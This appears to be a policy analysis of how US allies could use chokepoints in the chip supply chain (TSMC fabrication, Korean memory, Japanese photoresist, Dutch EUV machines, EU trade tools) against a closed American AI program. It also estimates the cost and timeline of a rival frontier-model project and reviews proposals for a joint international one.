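The Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and it makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. If TSMC stopped making them, Nvidia's customers would notice within weeks, and no other company could replace the lost output for years. This gives Taiwan more leverage than any other ally, but Taiwan is also the least free to use it, because it counts on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion.

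Taiwan's government does impose a milder restriction by requiring TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan, which protects the island's importance for a while. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, though it still sent them to Taiwan for packaging. Each new stage of production in Arizona will reduce what Taiwan could withhold.

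### South Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Nvidia can't ship its AI processors without it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung sold about four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron sold nearly all the rest. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025, so stocks are small, and a halt in South Korean exports would cut the supply of American AI chips within a few months. Micron could not fill the gap quickly, and it makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

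Halting chip shipments would badly hurt South Korea's own economy, because chips make up about a quarter of its exports. Washington could respond by blocking sales of the American equipment that Samsung and SK Hynix use, including in their Chinese factories, which need American permission for new tools. It could also impose tariffs. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff. South Korea also relies on American troops, so its president would be slow to start such a dispute.

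### Japanese materials and equipment

Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, and nearly all the photoresist for EUV machines. Tokyo Electron makes about nine-tenths of the equipment that applies it. Ajinomoto supplies almost all the insulating film used in packaging high-performance processors. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers can't stockpile much of it, and a halt in supply would reduce their output within a few months.

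Japan tried something similar in July 2019, when it tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chipmaking materials going to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labor. South Korean factories kept running. They obtained some photoresist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium, and Seoul paid local companies to develop substitutes. Japanese suppliers lost business, and Tokyo had lifted the restrictions by 2023. A limited restriction by a single country gave South Korea time to find other suppliers, though a complete halt would have been harder to survive.

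Washington has also punished an allied supplier before. In 1987 a Toshiba subsidiary was found to have sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union. The Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products from the United States for at least two years, and the company's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

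### Electricity and sites

Canada, France and Norway have abundant energy, and the United States might want to build data centers there if its program ran short of power. But most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States, and if the program were secret, Washington would prefer to train its models at home. An ally that refused new sites would lose an investment and would hurt the program only after several years, if at all. Washington could build in the Gulf states instead.

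Canada could withhold electricity, although its exports cover only about 1 percent of American consumption. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on power sold to three American states. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum.

### The European market and the anti-coercion instrument

The European Union accounts for about a sixth of the world's economic output, and American technology companies earn a great deal there. Alphabet earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A government program would need European sales less than today's developers do, but it might still depend on investors and cloud companies that wanted them.

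The EU's main legal tool is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment and intellectual property. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide, by qualified majority, whether coercion has occurred. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates, so the process could take most of a year.

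The legal definition is narrow. A foreign government must use, or threaten, a measure affecting trade or investment to change a decision that belongs to the EU or a member state. Lutnick's June order probably would not qualify, since he was responding to a security complaint and wanted nothing from Europe. A program that kept its best models at home for security reasons might not qualify either. If Washington made access conditional on the EU weakening the AI Act, the case would be much stronger.

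The EU had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026. Macron called for using it, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Financial markets had also fallen, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of its use contributed. If the EU did use it, Washington could respond by imposing tariffs or withholding chips. In August 2025 Trump threatened both against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies.

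| Lever | Position in 2025 | Estimated time before it hurts | Cost to the ally | Likely American answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV machines | The only producer | One to two years for new machines; months for repairs | Up to a third of ASML's revenue | Tariffs; a ban on American parts |
| Taiwanese fabrication | About 70 percent of contract chipmaking revenue | Weeks | Its main industry and possibly its security | Less military support |
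| South Korean HBM | About four-fifths of sales | Weeks to a few months | Much of its largest export | Tariffs; equipment bans; pressure over troops |
| Japanese photoresist | About nine-tenths of supply | A few months | Lost customers and new competitors | Tariffs; import bans; pressure over troops |
| Energy and sites | A small share of world compute | Years | Lost investment | Gulf sites; tariffs |
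| EU market | About a sixth of world output | Most of a year | Higher prices and weaker services | Tariffs; chip restrictions |

### The coercion shield

Most proposals for using these levers aim at access to American models. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) instead proposes using them to protect a frontier model project run by a group of middle powers. The project would require about three million American chips, and Washington could cripple it by refusing to let Nvidia sell them. To deter that refusal, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to restrict the EUV machines, raw materials and, with East Asian members, memory that American developers need.

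The coalition would ask only for continued chip sales. Washington would not have to share its models or change any law. Leicht thinks officials might accept this because they would expect the project to fail, and would rather tolerate it than endanger their own chip supply. The threat would also affect Nvidia, which can't stay in business without memory and chip factories, so the company would have a strong reason to persuade the White House to keep allowing sales to the project.

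Nvidia has won this kind of argument before. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped reverse a ban on chip sales to China in 2025, and Chinese customers spent $7.9 billion with the company in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer. At an assumed $35,000 a chip, Leicht's project would spend about $6.6 billion a quarter over four years, nearly as much as the Chinese customers did. But chips are so scarce that Nvidia could sell them to other buyers, so the risk to its own supplies would probably influence it more than the project's orders.

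Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal. That day House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Leicht had warned that Nvidia's influence might decline. The company still wants foreign customers, and the new pressure to limit exports concerns China rather than Europe. But Leicht's plan relies on someone who can call the president and change a policy, and Nvidia's next chief executive may not be able to do that.

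A larger problem is how long the allies' restrictions would take to work. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core of the coalition, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would have no memory chips to withhold and would control much less of the photoresist supply. It could refuse to supply new EUV machines, but this would affect the American program only after a year or two, while Washington could cut off chips to the coalition's own project at once. Withdrawing ASML's repair crews would work faster, but it would also slow the factories that make the project's chips.

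Leicht himself calls the shield a "highly risky bet" because it uses up leverage that could help allies gain access to American models or play the United States and China off against each other. The leverage isn't necessarily lost, since allies can repeat a threat that works, but Washington would find the threat harder to believe with each new demand. The Dutch might risk ASML's sales to protect a model they partly owned. They would be less convincing if they also threatened to withhold its machines over hospital access to Fable 5 and a steel tariff.

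Leicht also expects Washington to try to split the coalition by offering individual members data centers and exemptions from export controls, and thinks Britain is the likeliest to receive such an offer. To prevent defections, he suggests that each government commit most of its money, staff and computing in a form it can't take back. This would give governments a reason to stay, but the Dutch government could still let ASML keep exporting.

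The anti-coercion instrument might partly solve this. A single member state can't block an EU-wide export restriction, because governments vote on it by qualified majority. An American chip ban meant to make Europe abandon its project would also fit the legal definition of coercion better than the June order did. Still, other governments would hesitate to harm the Netherlands' most valuable company over Dutch objections.

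### What Washington offers instead

Washington is already making offers to allies, both individually and in groups. Its main diplomatic offer is Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement with Japan, South Korea and others. Taiwan and the EU attended the launch only as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that Pax Silica had 26 signatories by November 2026.

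The declaration's signatories agree to coordinate on minerals, energy, chips and data centers, and to protect sensitive technology from hostile countries. They hope to depend less on China. The declaration is not legally binding and does not guarantee anyone access to American models. ITIF counts 35 countries that have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, so governments can choose how closely to associate with the American project.

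Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, presents it as an alternative to the digital sovereignty that many allies want. According to Telepolis' *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami. USA sojusznikiem*, he argues that countries pursuing sovereignty duplicate one another's investments and all end up mediocre. A government that accepted this argument would contribute to an American-led supply chain instead of paying for a rival program.

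The American AI exports program is the commercial part of the offer. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, its 33 packages come with finance from the World Bank and US government lenders, and a new "tech corps" within the Peace Corps will help public services use AI. This help could matter a great deal to a country without capital or engineers. It would do less for France or Japan, which can already afford American systems and worry about losing access to them. The Atlantic Council warns that wholly American systems add to allies' fear of a "kill switch" and recommends combining American and allied technology.

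Neither Pax Silica nor the exports program limits the Commerce Department's power to withdraw a model. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the White House now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. An ally that supplied something scarce might do well by that standard, but it would have to keep proving its usefulness.

### Why the EU joined during the ban

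The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, thirteen days after Lutnick's order. That spring, member states had refused to let the Commission open talks, even as Helberg toured Europe to press the EU to join and said the AI Act kills innovation, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing.

By June, Sweden and Finland had joined on their own, and Germany and the Netherlands were about to. If the Commission had stayed out, it would have had no say in a group that included some of the EU's largest technology producers. The EU was one of nine new parties that the State Department announced at the June summit, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

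Signing also committed the EU to very little. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement without legal force, according to Euronews reporting cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Europe also had its own reason to cooperate, since China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard. These reasons applied whether or not Europeans could use Fable 5, which may explain why the ban did not stop the EU from joining.

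The EU joined Pax Silica, but Lutnick's partial waiver for Mythos 5 the next day did not include it. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* called the EU's accession an advanced form of vassalage, and French critics described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonize Europe. These criticisms overstate what a non-binding text can do, but the EU did give Washington a diplomatic success when it might have asked for something in return.

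### Resistance to the November upgrade

In November 2026 the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. European governments objected to the draft's vague definitions, its use of the term "super intelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

*Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* (Key4biz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the objections. Several governments wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". They feared that without such criteria, Washington could restrict almost anything and ask allies to follow. They remembered the Biden administration's unequal chip caps, which would have conflicted with the free movement of goods in the single market. They also worried that a proposed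 working group on "pro-innovation" policy would be used to press the EU to change its AI rules.

EU governments authorized the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, four days before the signing ceremony. The United States went ahead without the EU, and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, Canada, France and the Netherlands did not sign at the ceremony.

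The published text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted, includes a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The Commission had asked for a similar note to keep the text consistent with the AI Act, so it won that point without signing. It had less success with the definitions, and "sensitive technologies" still includes goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of producing them, if their theft or unauthorized transfer could endanger the participants. Washington could use this broad definition to ask the Dutch to restrict more of ASML's sales to China.

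The declaration is non-binding and provides no money. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, it also does not guarantee Europe a share in making chips or AI models. The article cites an Italian newspaper report that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign within days. If they do, the resistance will have changed one footnote and delayed their signatures.

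The signatories also called for coordination against economic coercion and supply disruptions. A member that withheld photoresist from American chipmakers would violate the spirit of that promise but would face no formal penalty. Japan and South Korea, which could apply some of the fastest pressure, have now signed. They could still argue that a domestic model is one of the trusted capabilities that another passage supports building across the participating countries.

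### Whether allies have to act together

*How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, by the technology investor Dada and seven co-authors including Maximilian Negele and Daan Juijn, argues that a single country's leverage is fragile because new technology can make it redundant and the United States can overpower that country. It calls for Europe to form a coalition of middle powers that would bargain for access using Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and British security expertise. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

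One country could disrupt chip production alone, because a factory can't use an EUV machine without photoresist. But allies need one another for protection against the response. If Japan acts alone, its customers can look for a Belgian supplier and Washington can concentrate its tariffs on Japan. If Japan, South Korea and the EU act together, customers have fewer alternative suppliers, and American tariffs on all three would raise prices for many more American companies.

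The United States already leads a group that pools allies' leverage over the chip supply chain, Pax Silica, and the group is aimed at China. Some Indian commentators have called it a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in that supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). To use the same chokepoints against Washington, Japan and South Korea would have to turn against the leader of a group they helped found and the country that defends them.

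Allies might find it easier to join a coalition that made offers instead of threats. Dada and her co-authors suggest that Europe host American data centers in return for firm access agreements, and raise its share of the world's AI compute to 20 percent within five years. No member would have to stop selling anything, so Washington would have less reason to split the group. But American companies would own many of the chips, and the US government would have to promise access too, as it would under Röttger's similar plan. If Washington broke that promise, the host governments could cut power to the data centers, though their own hospitals and companies might be among the customers.

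## What a rival frontier program would take

Allies that no longer trusted American promises could try to build a frontier model themselves. In June 2026, days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who proposed the coercion shield to protect such a project, estimated that it would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He calls the figure an informed guess and claims only to have the right order of magnitude, because his chip and data-center numbers could be far off. He doubts that any government will pay, and expects some readers to take his plan as proof that such a project could never work.

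### Adding up the $500 billion

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centers drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to hold political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing and requisitioned public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI firms | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power plants | $10 billion |
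| Electricity | $3 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents (first 18 months) | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell AI chips would have about the computing power of seven million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that buyers worldwide had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025, so the project would need nearly half as much again. Epoch AI also expected the largest single training run of late 2027 to use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

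The project would need more chips than a single training run requires because its researchers would also run experiments, refine the model after its main training, and keep thousands of coding agents working. Leicht thinks the low training costs reported for some Chinese models mislead people because they cover only the final run. But the project would have few customers to serve at first, so he estimates it would need about as much compute as one large American laboratory has already scheduled.

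His $275–300 billion works out to $50–55 billion per gigawatt, near the top of the range of other estimates. Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated $35 billion, while Nvidia gave investors a figure of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The chairman of the server maker Foxconn expects data centers with Nvidia's next chips, called Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

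Counting chips instead of gigawatts gives a figure closer to Leicht's. Bernstein priced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Three million chips would fill about 41,700 racks and cost $246 billion. Leicht's estimate is 12 to 22 percent higher, a plausible premium for a buyer that has never built such sites and wants them to be secure. At Bernstein's rates, the chips would need about seven gigawatts, so Leicht may have underestimated the power.

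He has probably underestimated the electricity bill too. The assumptions in an Epoch AI cost model imply that electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt of servers at American industrial prices, so $3 billion would run five gigawatts for one year. Foxconn's figure is about twice as high. But even if the bill were $15 billion, the project's total cost would rise by less than 3 percent.

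The $80 billion for political support is the hardest item to check. It would pay for guarantees on household electricity bills, cheaper power for industry, grants to regions that host data centers, and dividends for people the project harms. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes", though he notes that some governments have considered such spending anyway. Without it, the project would cost $406–431 billion.

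He does not estimate the costs after the project reaches the frontier. He expects a frontier model to help for about three months, after which American developers, with far more customers, would pull ahead again. The project would then need subsidies, government contracts, and perhaps rules that push European companies to buy from it. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price spread over the equipment's working life. Five gigawatts would cost about $42 billion a year, or $65 billion if the chips lasted only three years.

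### American investment and European emergencies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By the end of September they had spent more than $515 billion, slightly above Leicht's four-year total for the project. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because these companies run software for billions of people. But they would also bid against the project for chips, transformers and construction crews. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The project would spend about that much on data centers over four years.

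The spending is straining even the richest companies. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short. If shareholders force them to cut back, the project could buy chips more cheaply, though the cutbacks would also suggest that frontier AI earns less than governments had hoped.

The project would cost roughly €430 billion, and European governments have raised comparable sums in emergencies. The EU's pandemic recovery fund was €750 billion, and Germany announced up to €200 billion in 2022 to shield households and companies from energy prices. In 2025 Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow €500 billion for infrastructure over 12 years. If the EU, Canada and Australia paid for the project together, it would cost them about half a percent of their combined output each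 year for four years. They could afford this if their leaders considered AI as urgent as a pandemic.

Those packages were easier to defend to voters because they paid for wages, heating and railways at home. On Bernstein's figures, nearly three-fifths of the AI project's data-center budget would go to computing hardware, most of it from an American company. In return, the governments would own the laboratory and could later sell shares in it, an arrangement Leicht compares to Airbus. If the project failed, the governments would be left with the data centers and their aging chips.

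### Chips and the November rule

The project could still buy those chips legally in December 2026, despite the Commerce Department's November rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that data centers in Europe may keep buying and operating American hardware for ordinary customers. The rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's unequal chip caps for EU members.

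But the rule would give Washington some control over whom the project could sell to. Data centers that serve Chinese companies need a license starting at the equivalent of only about 300 Blackwell chips, counted across linked sites. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data center whose customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. If the project sold a model on that scale to a Chinese carmaker, its data centers could need American permission for their next chips.

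Designing a European chip would not avoid American law either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department kept its worldwide control over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Under the new rule, those factories also need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States recognises the designer as approved or authorized. Designers in the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada can still qualify, so they have a way to produce their own chips for as long as the United States allows it.

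Good relations with Washington did not guarantee an exemption from the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November, the day nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains (BIS 2026). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration but now face license requirements for advanced chips, with exceptions for some buyers. Israel also signed, and its chip designers cannot become authorized, though some may already have approved status.

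Earlier in 2026, American officials considered much harsher terms for allies. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, described a draft that might have required foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before their companies could buy 200,000 chips or more. The project would need 15 times that many. The department withdrew the draft in March but kept working on new rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had reportedly agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. The same terms would raise the project's total to about $760–810 billion.

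On paper, allies can therefore buy the chips, but none has yet tried to order so many for a rival laboratory. Leicht expects Washington to intervene if it starts to believe the project might succeed, perhaps after the coalition has committed most of the money. The coalition could reduce this risk by taking delivery early, but it can't install three million chips before it has the buildings and power for them.

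### Experienced researchers

Leicht wants to hire most of the engineers from American frontier laboratories because they know which methods work. He calls this a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. Researchers already carry ideas from one American company to another, so no laboratory keeps a secret for long. But laboratories are increasingly keeping each team's work from colleagues on other teams, so new recruits will know less.

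The $65 billion for staff has four parts:

- About seven founders would receive $2.5 billion in total, or roughly $350 million each.
- About 150 senior researchers would receive $10 billion.
- Some 3,000 other technical staff would receive $40 billion.
- At least $10 billion would replace the shares that recruits give up when they leave their present employers.

These add up to $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up. The amount for senior researchers looks too high, since he gives their pay as $5–8 million a year, or at most $4.8 billion over four years. The largest part is more realistic than it looks, because it works out at about $3.3 million per person per year, and OpenAI's London company spent the equivalent of about $3.1 million per employee in 2025. But OpenAI paid mostly in shares, and the project would have to pay in cash because its own shares might never be worth anything.

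Paying public money on that scale would be politically awkward, and pay alone would not be enough. Researchers also want to work for someone whose judgment they trust, so Leicht would choose the founders first and have them recruit the rest. David Silver has attracted DeepMind veterans to Ineffable Intelligence, which suggests that this can work.

Leicht would also absorb the teams at European and Canadian developers such as Mistral and Cohere. He budgets $25 billion for about half the sector, but buying Mistral alone could take more than half of that, since investors valued it at €11.7 billion in 2025. He wouldn't keep the companies' management or brands, because he thinks top researchers believe these companies have already failed to reach the frontier. The French government would find this hard to accept after spending three years promoting Mistral as a national success.

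A merger of the American laboratories would both help and hinder a rival's recruiting. A citizens-only rule would push out many of the foreign researchers the merged program most wanted. But officials could also classify the program's methods, and a researcher who took them to a European employer might then be prosecuted as a spy. Today the usual risk is a trade-secrets lawsuit. The best time to recruit would be the months between the merger's announcement and the start of its security rules.

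### The AI coding agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of a frontier laboratory's daily work. They write and run code, set up experiments and report the results. Leicht expects them to outnumber human workers at a frontier developer in 2027. A new laboratory would have no frontier agents of its own, so it would have to buy them from the companies it wanted to catch up with.

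Leicht sets aside only $3 billion for using American AI agents, because the difficulty is getting permission to use them. According to him, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival frontier models. He hopes OpenAI might sell access to set itself apart from Anthropic, or that American developers might let the project run their agents on its own computers. Both ideas depend on having several American companies to ask, whereas a merged program would be the only seller and would have no reason to help a rival.

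The project could instead use open-weight models as its first agents. They would be slower and make more mistakes, but no one could withdraw them. It could then train better agents of its own and use those to build the next version. The resulting delay depends on how much frontier agents speed up research. If they make researchers a tenth more productive, a late start matters little. If they double productivity, a laboratory without them for a year does about half as much research as its competitors, who also improve their agents during that year.

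### Two years to a frontier model

Leicht expects the project to produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first computers coming online. He thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after it starts if things go well.

This is possible for a well-funded company with a single owner. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and in February 2025 its Grok 3 model briefly led a popular public ranking. But xAI had no trouble buying American chips and did not need several governments to agree. Its position at the frontier was also not secure. Leicht points out that it now rents computing power to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that there is little profit in being second.

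Construction would probably take longer than Leicht's schedule allows. At the American sites Epoch AI tracks, builders need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of work to reach one gigawatt, and the project needs at least five gigawatts. The project could build in several countries at once, using renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Spain, nuclear power in France and Finland, and old industrial sites in Germany. Leicht points to the gas terminal that Germany built in 10 months after Russia cut its supplies in 2022. But Japan's plan for Noetra involves 14 months of construction for less than 1 percent of the chips this project would need.

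The $25 billion for temporary computing is meant to let researchers start at once. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus cluster. At that price, the money would rent a similar cluster for 20 months, if one were available. Public supercomputers such as JUPITER would add little, and the scientists who use them would object to losing them.

Leicht's two years also start only after the governments have agreed. The EU took 13 months to get from its 2020 recovery deal to the first large payments, which was fast. A more realistic schedule would be three to five years from the decision to a model as good as the best American one, assuming the chips arrive and the founders stay. By then, the American laboratories might have made the original target obsolete.

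### The argument against settling for less

A fast follower would cost much less, but Leicht sees no case in which building one is the right strategic answer to being cut off. If the United States withholds the best models, and those models determine which economies and armies succeed, a second-best model won't protect anyone. If the United States keeps selling its models, a government can buy them and spend its money on putting them to use.

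He accepts that followers also weaken the American developers' bargaining position a little, work well where the best model isn't needed, and let companies train on private data without sharing it. He would encourage followers as ordinary economic policy.

His argument is strongest where an opponent's or competitor's model matters, as in cyberdefense, some military uses and AI research itself. It is weaker for most work in hospitals, offices and factories, because a model that summarises medical notes accurately, for example, will still do so after a better one appears elsewhere.

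It also leaves out unreliable access, which allies experienced in June. During a cut-off, a hospital has either a weaker model or none, so a weaker model that keeps working may be worth a great deal. Governments have to start building the follower before a cut-off, rather than waiting to see whether one lasts. They have to pay for it in advance, as they do for emergency fuel stocks, even though it looks wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

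Betting on a different kind of AI would be cheaper still. Europe's EFAI laboratory is doing this with models of the physical world, and Leicht mentions two other attempts, Ami and LawZero. He considers them reasonable long shots. But a successful new method would probably also work better with more computing power. The American laboratories have the most, and they might find the method first or copy it quickly.

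### What following costs now

Developers behind the frontier have recently stayed close to it. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated the gap at about three months, using an index of many benchmarks. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, since developers can train for well-known tests. Most of the leading open models came from China, and European ones were further behind.

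Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Training costs have also fallen, but more slowly.

Negele and colleagues estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year and that better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model by two thirds each year. At these rates, a follower that is one year behind but knows the latest methods would need roughly one fifteenth of the leader's present compute. For a lag of *k* years, the share is (1/15)<sup>*k*</sup>. If the leader kept its new methods secret and the follower found none itself, the share would be (1/5)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table applies these shares to Leicht's three million chips and prices them at Bernstein's rate of about $82,000 each, including the data center.

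| Distance behind the leader | Chips and cost if new methods spread | Chips and cost if they stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 775,000 chips, $63 billion | 1.3 million chips, $110 billion |
| One year | 200,000 chips, $16 billion | 600,000 chips, $49 billion |
| Two years | 13,000 chips, $1 billion | 120,000 chips, $10 billion |

The real costs would be higher, particularly in the bottom row. Experiments don't shrink in proportion to the final training run, and a follower with many customers needs chips to serve them. But even if the true figure were twice as high, following a year behind would cost less than a tenth of Leicht's $500 billion, as long as methods still spread. That is close to the roughly €20 billion that the EU originally planned for its gigafactories, though it intended those to serve many users.

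### How a closed program would widen the gap

All estimates of these lags come from a period when American developers sold access to their best models. A closed US program would leave followers much less to copy. Leicht adds that followers might not even know what the best models could do.

Secrecy alone would make the follower's position much worse. In the table, a follower with 200,000 chips stays a year behind if methods spread, but ends up about 20 months behind if they stay secret. The 20-month estimate assumes that the follower discovers nothing for itself, which is too pessimistic, and that it already knows how the leader trained its older models, which may be too optimistic.

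The coding agents might then keep widening the gap. Suppose the American program kept its best agents to itself, and they let it complete 18 months of research, at today's pace, each year. A follower that completed 12 months' worth would fall another six months behind every year. It would no longer be a fast follower unless it built agents that were nearly as good.

Consolidation would also slow the leader in some ways. American laboratories learn from one another when staff move between them. A merged program would gain once from pooling their secrets, but would then have no American competitors to learn from. Security rules that kept its teams apart would also slow research. Chinese developers might keep publishing open-weight models, which allies could study and improve, although those developers would no longer have American models to learn from.

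A follower two or three years behind the leader could still be useful to users who cared more about the task than about who had the better model. But for cyberdefense, an ally with only a follower would have to negotiate for American help, or hope that the American program chose to repair flaws in software that both countries use.

Leicht rejects compromises between a follower and the full project because he thinks governments would weaken the plan until it could no longer reach the frontier. But both projects could use the same power connections, building permits, secure sites and few hundred experienced researchers, which take years to assemble. A coalition could pay for these now and decide later whether to buy 200,000 chips or three million, at the risk that the US might no longer sell them by then.

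## Which response would pay, and whether it would restart the race

A government that could afford a rival program might still do better by paying to join the American one. That depends on how long its access to the American program would last, how likely a rival is to succeed, and what each would cost. The choice also matters outside the alliance, because a second Western program could bring back the pressure to race that some advocates of consolidation hope to end.

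### A paid share as the first choice

Belfield argued in 2024 that allies would most like to join a US-led project, paying part of its costs and contributing chips, researchers or electricity. If the US insisted on going it alone, they could start their own joint project. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative", but thinks it might be credible enough to persuade the US to include them.

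The joint project would combine the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield thought the core of the project could be a European plan for AI research, reportedly worth €100 billion over five to seven years. The laboratory that seven European countries launched in December 2026 has about a hundredth of that for its first phase.

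Washington would have its own reasons to admit allies, who could take on part of a debt that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. China might also fear a joint project less, because an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with a system that several governments were watching.

Belfield thinks the US government would make the main decisions and consult its allies, who wouldn't have a veto. A project that needed everyone's consent could deadlock, and under simple majority voting the allies could outvote the country that contributed the most. He thinks the allies' influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave.

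He writes that members could use the resulting model either by sending requests to the project's own computers or through a licensed company or agency in each country that holds the weights. The difference should matter a great deal to an ally worried about another cut-off like the one in June, because Washington could not switch off weights held in Tokyo or London.

Belfield's main concern about the joint project is defense. If Washington threatened to withdraw its protection, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to defend themselves or ask Britain or France to extend their nuclear umbrellas, and he finds both options doubtful. This weakens the allies' threat considerably, because a joint project without East Asia would lose most of its chip industry.

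### A treaty modeled on Intelsat

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty for such a partnership. The partnership would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. It is modeled on Intelsat, the US-led satellite organization.

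The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

The plan also gives allies physical safeguards. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centers with a kill switch. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders. MacAskill concedes that Washington might reject the kill switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

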